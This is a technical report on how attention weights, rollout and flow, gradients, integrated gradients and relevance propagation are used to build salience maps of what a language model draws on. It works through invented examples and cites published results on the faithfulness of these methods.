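# Attention and salience maps as measures of what language models use

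## What a language model can draw on, and what a map of it shows

A salience map of a language model gives each piece of the text the model has read, whether a word, a sentence or a whole document, a score for how much it contributed to a particular output. Researchers compute the scores from the model's attention weights, from gradients, or by deleting pieces of the input and running the model again. Related methods score the documents in the training data instead. People usually make these maps to check whether an answer rests on a report they supplied, or to find which passage led to a mistake. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit.

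### From tokens to a prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. When it produces a token, its context is the prompt, any documents that came with the prompt, and its own output so far. From the context, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. In many experiments in this field, researchers change something and measure the effect on the probability of an answer.

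The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer in a stack then adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream, and each position in the text has its own. In each layer, many attention heads, working in parallel, copy information from one position's stream to another's, and a feed-forward block updates each position using only that position's stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary token. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

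Every attention head contains a softmax of its own. To update position i, the head computes a query vector qᵢ for that position, and a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ for each position j up to and including i. (In a language model, a mask hides the later positions.) All of these come from the residual stream, through matrices that the model learned in training. The attention weight that position i gives to position j is

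aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors and m runs over the same positions as j. The division by √d is there because Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products would leave training with almost no gradient to follow. The head then outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors,

headᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

and one more matrix writes the result into the residual stream at position i.

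Elhage and colleagues point out that these steps can be separated into two parts. The query-key part determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value part determines what it copies from them and what effect that has. An attention weight comes entirely from the query-key part, so a weight of 0.8 on a token shows that the head attended strongly to it but not what the head copied. A head's weights also have to sum to 1 even if nothing in the text is relevant to it, and a large part of the total often falls on the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink.

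### Context and in-weight knowledge

A language model asked for the capital of Poland, with no document attached, will answer "Warsaw". The answer comes from in-weight knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can reproduce without finding it in the context. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a common account of how this works, in which the feed-forward block acts as a memory. One of its matrices holds patterns to match against the residual stream, and the other holds the vectors that the block adds when a pattern matches. The word "Poland" in the question still matters because it triggers the recall, but the fact is not in the text, so no position on a map of the text corresponds to it.

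*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested which answer 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters give when the context contradicts a memorized fact. For example, a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Across 47,299 prompts about world capitals, the models gave the memorized answer 30% of the time on average, compared with 58% for official languages and 7% for company founders. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often. A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that a model relied on the context over its memory, because it may never have learned the fact. The smaller models could not say who wrote the books in the test even when the prompt contained no false statement.

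Rewording the same question changed the rate of memorized answers by as much as 95 percentage points in one model. The largest difference was between a plain question and a sentence that starts with "Of course". *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) supports this with evidence from inside models, which appear to encode a single fact separately for different tasks, whereas a database would keep one record. So it makes little sense to ask whether a given model relies on its context in general. The obvious control is to remove the documents and check whether the model can still answer, but the result applies only to the form of question tested.

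*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out a further limit of conflict tests like these. They measure how often the model's answer follows the context, but not which segments of the context influenced it. Salience maps are supposed to identify those segments.

### A question with four passages

An invented example helps to keep the possibilities apart. The question is "In what year did the Tessamy Bridge open?", and four passages come with it:

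- A: "The Tessamy Bridge opened to traffic in 1931."
- B: "Since 1931, drivers have had a way across the river at Tessamy."
- C: "The Tessamy Bridge is a steel arch, and its design dates from 1928."
- D: "Tomato seedlings need about six hours of sun a day."

Passage A states the answer and B repeats it in other words. C is on the topic but does not answer the question, and D is unrelated. If the model answers "1931", it cannot have learned the year in training, because the bridge does not exist. If the passages and question were about the Eiffel Tower and 1889 instead, the layout would be the same, but the model could very likely answer without any of the passages.

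### Use, support and faithfulness

A model *uses* an item if its output would have differed, in a stated respect, had the item been absent or different. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) relies on a similar counterfactual definition. It looks for the parts of a context that led a model to a statement, reasoning that removing such a part should substantially change the response. If the statement came from knowledge in the model's weights, a correct attribution credits no part of the context.

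The definition also applies to training data, where the question is what a model would have produced if it had been trained on everything except one document. Retraining a large model for each document is infeasible, so researchers mostly estimate the effect, for instance with influence functions.

The words "in a stated respect" matter because whether a document contributed to an answer depends on what kind of change is being tested. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts the diameter of the moon at 3,475 kilometers. Suppose that without a certain training document it would have answered "3,475,000 meters". Only the wording differs, so on a test of meaning the document did not contribute. If the model would instead have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document did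 contribute, because the meaning differs. A test that measures only the probability of the original wording might count the document in both cases.

Passages A and B both give the year, so if either is deleted, the model can still read it in the other. Deleting only one may make no difference to the answer, so under a strict reading of the definition, the model used neither. But if both are deleted, the model no longer gives the answer. The definition therefore has to apply to sets of items as well as single ones, and a passage's score always depends on what else was in the context.

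Passage D illustrates the opposite worry, that the definition is too broad. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues found that putting an irrelevant passage before a question was enough to make models disregard an answer they had learned in training, in over 60% of cases across six models. Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In one mid-sized model, the share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93%, while in some models of other families it fell by up to 39 points. By the definition, these models used the passage about plant cells, which sounds absurd. The second counterfactual, "or different", resolves this by replacing D with another unrelated passage of the same length. If the output doesn't change, the model was sensitive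 to the presence of some text there, not to what D says about tomatoes.

Whether a passage *supports* an answer is a separate question. Worledge and colleagues call a source corroborative if it supports or implies what the model wrote, and contributive if it helped produce the output. Support is a relation between two texts, so A and B support "1931" even if the model that wrote it never saw them, whereas contribution depends on the model. The difference is clearest when the model errs. If it misreads C and answers "1928", nothing in the context supports that answer, but C contributed to it, and someone tracing the error needs to find C. Citations that a model writes into its answer are usually claims about support, and they can be correct without showing anything about how the model produced the answer.

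Even if an answer cannot be worked out without a particular source, a model may produce it without using that source. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, tested something close to this with 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver infers the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. In 46 of the puzzles, at least one sentence was indispensable by their criterion. One puzzle about Pali, for example, contains the word *hoti* ("is") in only one sentence, and two of the questions need it. The researchers deleted such sentences and told three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, to abstain wherever the information was insufficient, but the models rarely did. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well as before on a version that it had itself judged unsolvable.

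That result is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Each score averages over a whole puzzle, and a deletion usually damages only a minority of the questions. Even a word that occurs only once may have parts that recur in other sentences, so a good solver could rebuild it. Majmudar and Filatova leave open whether the correct answers come from memory of the published puzzles, general knowledge of languages or plain inference. Still, the result does imply that one cannot infer a model's sources from the logic of the task.

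A map is *faithful* to the degree that it agrees with what drove the output. An unfaithful map can still look sensible. Almost any reader will think a map that highlights passage A is right, because A is where they would look, even if the model took the year from B. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution methods, therefore tells students to treat a high score as a hypothesis and test it by intervening. If "France" scores high in a map for "The capital of France is", students can replace it with "Italy" and see whether the model now answers "Rome".

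### Breadth and depth

People who look at such maps often want to know how widely a model has drawn on its material and how much any of it mattered. These are separate questions, and the literature has no agreed terms for them, so this report uses its own two working definitions, given below.

*Breadth* is the number of distinct items that carry a real share of the attribution. To compute it, divide each score by the total, so that the shares p sum to 1, and take

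breadth = exp(−Σ p ln p)

This measure of breadth is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which ecologists use as an "effective number" of species. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) explains that it equals n when n items have equal shares, and that for uneven shares it gives the number of equally important items that would be just as diverse. Suppose a map of the bridge example gives A a share of 0.7 and B, C and D 0.1 each. A's term, −0.7 ln 0.7, is 0.250 and the other three are 0.230 each, for a sum of 0.940. The exponential of that is 2.56, so the breadth is about 2.6 items out of a possible 4.

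The figure depends on conventions. Another formula from the same family, 1/Σp², gives small shares less weight and would return 1.9 for the same map. Many methods also give negative scores to pieces of text that made the output less likely, and the analyst has to either drop these scores or take their absolute values before calculating shares. The effective number also treats all items as wholly distinct, a limitation van Dam stresses. A and B count as two items although they carry the same fact, so a model that draws on one claim repeated in ten copies of a press release can appear to use a very wide range of information.

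Other researchers measure something like breadth by intervening on the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete sources and count those whose removal changes the probability of the model's original response by at least a factor of two. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, keep only the N tokens with the highest attention weights at every head and position, and look for the smallest N at which the model's prediction loss stays within a set tolerance. They distinguish this N from the number of truly useful tokens, which nobody observes. If useless tokens outrank useful ones, N must grow to include them, although the model has no more information to draw on. There is no reason to expect these counts to agree with the effective number or with each other.

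*Depth* is how strongly the output depends on an item, and whether it depends on the item's content or only on its wording. Breadth doesn't measure depth, because it is calculated from shares of the total, which don't show how large the total was. Suppose the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.9 with all four passages in place and 0.03 with A and B removed, a drop of 3.4 in the natural logarithm. In the Eiffel Tower version, the probability of "1889" might fall from 0.99 to 0.95, a drop of only 0.04 in the logarithm. The two maps could have identical shares, and so the same breadth of 2.6, even though only the first answer depends much on the passages.

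For the other half of the definition, two edits are more informative than a deletion. The first changes only the year in A and B, to 1934. If the answer changes to match, it depends on the content. The second keeps the original year but rephrases the sentences. If the answer changes this time, the wording matters too. Fouilhé and colleagues made an edit somewhat like the second when they replaced their one-sentence false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim. Answers that followed the context became more frequent in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 percentage points. However, the longer passage also elaborates on the claim, so some of that gain may be due to content.

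## What the mathematics of attention allows a map to say

Measuring breadth or depth requires a score for each piece of the context. Attention weights are the easiest scores to obtain, because the model already computes them. Many maps are just these weights, averaged over heads and sometimes over layers. How much such a map can show depends largely on algebra, so part of the answer can be worked out before running any experiments.

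### A weight is not a contribution

Summing a head's weighted value vectors and writing the sum into the residual stream are both linear steps, so the output matrix can just as well act on each value vector before the summing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use this to write the head's output at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

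Here xⱼ is the vector that position j brings to the layer, Wⱽ and bⱽ turn it into a value vector, and Wᴼ is the output matrix. Position j adds the product aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), so its contribution depends on the transformed vector f(xⱼ) as well as the attention weight aᵢⱼ. Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.9, and the transformed vector there has length 0.1. That position adds a vector of length 0.09. If another position gets the remaining weight of 0.1 and its transformed vector has length 3, it adds a vector of length 0.3, which is more than three times as long despite having a ninth of the weight.

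If the vector lengths varied little, or at random, the weights would still be a fair proxy. Kobayashi and colleagues checked this on 992 stretches of Wikipedia text in BERT, a 2018 model that reads a text in both directions at once and fills in masked words. Within a typical head, the lengths varied modestly, with a standard deviation of about 22% of their mean, but the variation was far from random. BERT's input contains a marker that separates two passages, and heads give this marker a great deal of weight. Its vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it added little. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), so the weights mislead most about the tokens that dominate the map. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were hardly different.

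Length still leaves out direction. If the two vectors in the example point the same way, the output has length 0.39. If they point in opposite directions, it has length 0.21, and the position with nine tenths of the attention has cancelled part of what the other one wrote. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, build this into a single score:

cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × (‖f(xⱼ)‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos θᵢⱼ

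where oᵢ is the output and θᵢⱼ is the angle between it and f(xⱼ). These scores sum to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative. With the two vectors aligned, the low-weight position scores 0.77 and the high-weight one 0.23. With the vectors opposed, the scores are 1.43 and −0.43.

In Llama 3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, attention weights alone accounted for 5.5% of the variance in this score, or 44.9% with the first token left out. Multiplying the weight by the cosine raised the second figure to 83.4%, while multiplying it by the relative length raised it only to 57.9%. Direction seems to matter more than length in this model. But because the score is by definition the product of all three factors, these percentages measure how poorly the weight alone approximates it, not whether it matters to the model's predictions. To test that, Cunningham and Muça Cirone set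 the value vectors of selected tokens to zero at every layer in four models. Of four measures, raw weights were the worst at identifying the tokens whose zeroing hurt prediction, and contribution scores were the best. The tests did not zero the first token or others like it.

Even a perfect account of what a position adds to one layer does not explain the model's answer. The vector a position adds can point in exactly the same direction as the layer's output and still have no effect on the next token if no later layer responds to that direction.

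### Different weights with the same output

If a head's value vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 for three tokens, attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. An attention map would show the middle token as by far the most important in the first case and the least important in the second. The rest of the model receives 1 in both cases, so it computes the same answer.

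Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is the normal situation for long inputs. They call weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Stack the transformed vectors of n tokens as the rows of a matrix T, so that a row of weights a produces the output aT. Each row of T comes from a value vector with only dᵥ numbers in it, so T has rank at most dᵥ. If n is larger than dᵥ, some rows are linear combinations of others, and there are nonzero vectors u with uT = 0. Then

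(a + u)T = aT

and the output can't distinguish a from a + u. These vectors u form a space of at least n − dᵥ dimensions.

For a + u to be a possible set of attention weights, its entries must also sum to 1 and none may be negative. The sum stays at 1 if the entries of u add up to zero, a linear condition that removes at most one dimension. Softmax never returns an exact zero, so every entry of a is positive and stays positive after adding a small enough multiple of u. In the example, u is (0.2, −0.4, 0.2). BERT's heads have value vectors of 64 numbers, so with 66 or more tokens, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. For a 1,000-token document, the weights could change in at least 935 independent directions without changing the output.

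A head cannot produce just any set of weights, because it has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that the table of query-key products, which feeds the softmax, has rank no higher than the length of the key vectors. Brunner and colleagues had not imposed this limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small classifier, with key vectors of length 64, on film reviews. They took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each. Every set would have required a table of higher rank than the head can produce.

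Reachable alternatives may still exist. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew their alternatives at random, and random tables nearly always have full rank. They still describe attention weights as prone to be non-unique. The rank limit also applies only to the products before the softmax. *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025) notes that softmax can turn a low-rank table into a full-rank table of weights.

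The three-token head, with keys that are also single numbers, shows that either side can be right. If the keys are 0, 1 and 0, a query of 1.10 produces the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and a query of −0.69 produces 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so the head can produce both sets. If the keys are 0, 1 and 2, a larger query always shifts weight toward the larger values, so each output has exactly one reachable set of weights. Whether a trained head can produce the same output with different weights depends on how its keys relate to its values, which the general theorem does not settle.

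Another response is to remove the part of the weights that has no effect. Brunner and colleagues subtract from a its projection onto the space of all u with uT = 0, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removed the peak of attention on the separator marker in the middle layers. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) uses a similar projection that also keeps the sum at 1. This projection can produce negative weights, contrary to the paper's claim: weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on the values 0, 1 and 2 become about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The two corrections also give different results. For the head with output 1, Brunner and colleagues' version gives 0, 0.2 and 0.4, while Naim and Asher's gives each token 1/3. Each correction gives a unique answer, but that answer depends on the convention the analyst chose.

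Non-identifiability is less of a problem than it sounds for someone who wants to know what a model used, because the person drawing the map has the actual weights, which carry information that the output lacks. If the middle token's value were 2 instead of 1 and the weights stayed the same, the head would output 1.6 with the first set of weights and 1.2 with the second. The weights therefore bear on what would happen if the token were different, which is how use is defined. (A different token would usually have a different key as well, which would shift the weights.) But the size of the weights doesn't explain the output that the head actually produced.

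### Positions stop being tokens

So far, this section has treated each position as standing for the token written there, which is accurate only in the first layer. In later layers, each position's residual stream also holds whatever earlier heads have copied into it. A head in layer 20 that attends to the word "bridge" therefore reads a mixture that may include the year from the other end of the sentence.

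Brunner and colleagues estimated how much each input token contributes to the vector at each position in BERT by measuring how sensitive the vector is to a small change in that token. In sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens, a token's median share of the total sensitivity at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. At about 30% of positions in the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own token.

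Still, a linear map trained to recover the original token from a last-layer vector found the right one 93% of the time, by looking for the nearest match within the same input. A position can thus remain recognizable as "bridge" even when most of what determines its vector came from elsewhere. Maps of late layers may look so readable because the labels along the axis are correct, even though they describe only a small part of the content.

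### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back through the layers to the input. Both start by averaging the weights over a layer's heads, which gives one matrix W per layer. Since each layer adds its result to what was already in the stream, they mix W with the identity matrix I, which stands for a position keeping its own content:

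A = ½W + ½I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first:

R = A⁽ᴸ⁾ A⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ A⁽¹⁾

The entry Rᵢⱼ is the share of position i that the method traces to token j. To compute it, the method treats every weight as a proportion, multiplies the proportions along each path from i down to j, and adds the products.

Take three tokens and two layers, with these averaged weights. Position 1 can attend only to itself.

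| Layer | Position | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

After mixing with the identity, the rows become (0.4, 0.6, 0), (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). Position 3 in the second layer then draws on the tokens as follows:

- Token 1: 0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.265
- Token 2: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.405
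- Token 3: 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.330

The second layer gave position 1 a weight of only 0.1, but token 1 ends up with over a quarter of the total, mostly because the first layer had already mixed much of token 1 into position 2.

Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. For each token j it looks for the largest flow from the top position s down to j:

flow(j) = max Σᵥ g(s, v), with 0 ≤ g(u, v) ≤ A(u, v)

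where g(u, v) is the amount passing from u to v, and inflow must equal outflow at every point in between. In a two-layer case, each path can carry as much as its narrower pipe. Token 1 gets 0.05 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.55, token 2 gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and token 3 gets 0.55. The results don't sum to 1 because each token has the whole network to itself in turn. By Abnar and Zuidema's count, the cost of flow grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a text ten times as long takes ten thousand times the work. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its comparisons for that reason.

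The first results for rollout and flow were encouraging, but they came from a small model with a single grammatical task. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out each word in turn and recorded the effect on the prediction. The average rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for last-layer attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a sentiment classifier, where the comparison was with gradients, all three methods did badly, at 0.09 for last-layer weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

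Rollout has fared worse on a modern language model. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1-8B 350 questions whose answers appear word for word in an accompanying passage, and scored how well each map ranked the answer's tokens above the rest. Rollout scored 0.147, barely above the 0.113 for random scores, while a method based on relevance propagation reached 0.565. A map can highlight the answer without being faithful, but rollout also did much worse than that method when Lan and colleagues removed tokens in the order each map ranked them.

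The mask that hides later tokens causes part of the problem. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so any share of attention traced back to it stays there, and each additional layer moves more of the total toward the start of the text. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias, though their models had no such mask. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) later proved that when attention is the only path between layers, the traced share converges exponentially on the first token as depth grows, regardless of the text's content.

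The other part is the factor of one half. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a share λ for attention and 1 − λ for the existing stream, and estimates λ for each layer from the sizes of the vectors. The paper compares the resulting profiles with gradient-based measurements of how much each position influences the next token, on a scale where an error of 1 means all the influence is at the wrong end of the text. Over 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average error was 0.62 without any residual path, 0.60 with the fixed half, and 0.09 with the estimated shares. This large improvement was measured on averages over many texts, so it shows that the corrected method gets the typical influence of a position right, but not that it can identify the passage behind a particular answer.

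Standard attention rollout and attention flow ignore the value vectors, so they can give a high score to a token that contributes little. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length only 0.09. Both methods also ignore the feed-forward layers, which can amplify, transform or erase what attention brought in. Their scores are never negative, so a passage that made the answer less likely looks the same as one that made it more likely. They also take the attention weights as given, so they can miss a token that matters because it changes where a head attends, even though little of its own content is copied.

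### Breadth from averaged weights

All of this affects any attempt to count how many items a model drew on. Applying the breadth formula to the two-layer example gives a different figure for almost every way of combining the same recorded weights:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-layer weights | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 1.9 |
| Average of both layers | 0.150 | 0.700 | 0.150 | 2.3 |
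| Rollout, λ = 1 | 0.760 | 0.220 | 0.020 | 1.9 |
| Rollout, λ = ½ | 0.265 | 0.405 | 0.330 | 3.0 |
| Rollout, λ = 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.128 | 0.837 | 1.7 |
| Flow, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.306 | 0.389 | 0.306 | 3.0 |

The three versions of rollout differ only in how much of each layer's result they attribute to attention, yet each ranks a different token first. An analyst who chooses λ without measuring that share is in effect choosing how broad the map is.

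Averaging over heads adds another error, because every head's weights sum to 1 however little the head writes. If four heads each attend to a different passage of the bridge example, their averaged weights have a breadth of 4. But if the head on passage A writes a vector of length 3 and the others write vectors of length 0.1, the breadth calculated from those lengths is 1.5. The map can also look too narrow when the first token receives most of the weight but the heads draw real content from many places. Breadth can mislead even for a single head. For the head with values 0, 1 and 2, weights with any breadth from just above 1 up to 3 can give the same output.

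High breadth in averaged weights is therefore evidence that the heads read from many positions, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on many sources. Nor does low breadth show that the answer depends on few. If the question about the bridge comes after the four passages, heads in early layers may copy "1931" from A and B into the positions of the question. The final position then needs to attend only to the question in the last layers, and a map of those layers would give almost no weight to passages A and B.

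## Scores computed from gradients and relevance propagation

A gradient reflects the whole computation, from the vectors of the input tokens through every head and feed-forward block to the output, while a map of attention weights covers only one step. Developers already compute gradients to train models, so the software exists. The simplest gradient map needs one ordinary run of the model and one backward pass, which works through the layers in reverse.

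### The gradient and gradient times input

Let f be the output to explain, usually a token's logit, which is its score before the final softmax. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ gives the rate at which f changes when the input vector xᵢ of token i changes slightly. Two simple scores come from it:

gradient score = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

gradient × input score = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) calls the length of the gradient a measure of sensitivity and reserves "saliency" for the marginal effect of the actual input, which gradient times input estimates. For example, if f = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the inputs are 0 and 50, the gradients are 3 and 0.1, so the output is far more sensitive to x₁. Gradient times input gives 0 and 5, because the whole output of 5 comes from x₂.

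That works because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple case where it fails:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both scores are 0, even though removing the input would lower f from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. Redundant passages, such as A and B in the bridge example, could cause saturation, and both passages may then score near zero.

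The final softmax saturates too. The derivative of a token's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Many methods therefore explain the logit instead of the probability, but then a sentence that raises the logits of "1931" and "1928" equally gets credit for "1931" without making it any more likely relative to "1928".

### Integrated gradients

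Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to choose a baseline x′ that stands for missing input, move in a straight line from there to the real input x, and average the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the function above, with baseline 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is therefore ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the increase in f. A token's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its vector. Software approximates the integral in steps, typically 20 to 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues, so the method takes that many times as much computation as a plain gradient.

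The scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Because of this property, called completeness, a small total means that the real input hardly changed the output compared with the baseline, whereas attention weights always sum to 1. A complete map therefore carries some information about depth as well as breadth.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because, with the empirical tests they considered, they could not tell whether a poor result came from a bad attribution method, a misbehaving model or an unnatural test input. They proved that, among methods that integrate along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. Methods that average over several paths can also meet this condition while giving different scores. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline 0 and inputs 1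 and 3, integrated gradients, the straight-line method, assigns the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley method, which averages over every order of adding the inputs, assigns half to each. The researchers acknowledge that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

### The baseline for text

A black image is a fairly natural baseline for a picture, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a vector of zeros. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average token vector as options, and keeps structural markers the same in the baseline and the input so that they score 0. An analyst can also keep the question about the bridge the same in both, so that only the passages receive nonzero scores. *AxBench* (2025), which applies integrated gradients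 to vectors inside the model, uses the embedding of a single space as the baseline.

These choices are not interchangeable, because each represents a missing token differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token in a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in masked positions and so has learned to process missing tokens. Models that generate one token at a time have no such trained baseline. They never receive a zero vector in training, and most points on the path from it to a real token's vector don't correspond to any word. For text, Bau Lab recommends a variant that follows a curved path closer to the vectors of actual words.

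The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that integrated gradients "performs poorly for LLMs". In its example, the method starts from a baseline of zeros and gives early tokens so much credit that the decisive word, "Columbia", no longer stands out. Gradients near the baseline, where the inputs look least like real text, are large and dominate the average. However, *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared on language models. Both could be right, because integrated gradients could outperform the plain gradient and still perform poorly.

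### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it backward through the model, using a separate rule for each kind of operation instead of the gradient. Ideally no relevance is lost, so every layer's total equals the logit. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) provides rules for the whole transformer.

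A linear layer computes zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ. The relevance Rⱼ of each output goes back to the inputs in proportion to the terms of that sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢxᵢ Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the bias bⱼ absorbs its share of the relevance. A function with one input and one output, such as the activation in a feed-forward block, passes all its relevance back to its input.

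Each term of an attention head's output is a weight multiplied by a value, and the rule splits the term's relevance equally between the two. The three-token head from before has weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If its middle value is changed so that the values are 0, 2 and 2, the output is 1.6. If the output's relevance is also 1.6, the three terms receive 0, 1.2 and 0.4, so the values and the weights each receive 0, 0.6 and 0.2.

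The relevance on the weights then goes back through the softmax. With zⱼ now standing for the query-key scores that enter it, the rule is

R(zⱼ) = zⱼ (R(aⱼ) − aⱼ Σₘ R(aₘ))

The scores behind these weights were 0, 1.10 and 0. The middle score gets 1.10 × (0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.13, the other two get nothing, and the remaining 0.67 goes to a hidden bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by arguing that softmax returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from them. The 0.13 is then split between the query and the middle key.

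Normalization layers rescale each vector to a standard size, so doubling a vector before such a layer hardly changes the result. The gradient in the direction of the vector is therefore almost zero, and gradient times input loses nearly all the relevance there. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified these layers and the attention heads as the main reasons gradients are unreliable in transformers. They passed relevance through the normalization unchanged, a rule AttnLRP also adopts. For attention, they treated the weights as constants and sent all relevance through the values, so their method, like rollout, can miss a token that only affects where a head attends.

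*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes this kind of propagation as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, so it needs only one backward pass, while removing tokens one at a time takes a separate run for each. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP by replacing tokens in order of their scores, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least, and measuring the area between the two curves. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with Llama 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93, Ali and colleagues' version 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18. On question answering with Flan-T5-XL, AttnLRP scored 1.76 and Ali and colleagues' version 1.74, a difference well within the margin of error. Tracing the attention weights seems to matter much less when the answer appears in a passage.

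The same pass also scores neurons inside the model, where knowledge stored in the weights might show up. When a small model completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", Achtibat and colleagues found a high-scoring neuron that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store. Since they changed both neurons together, the experiment doesn't measure how much "Arctic" depended on the cold neuron.

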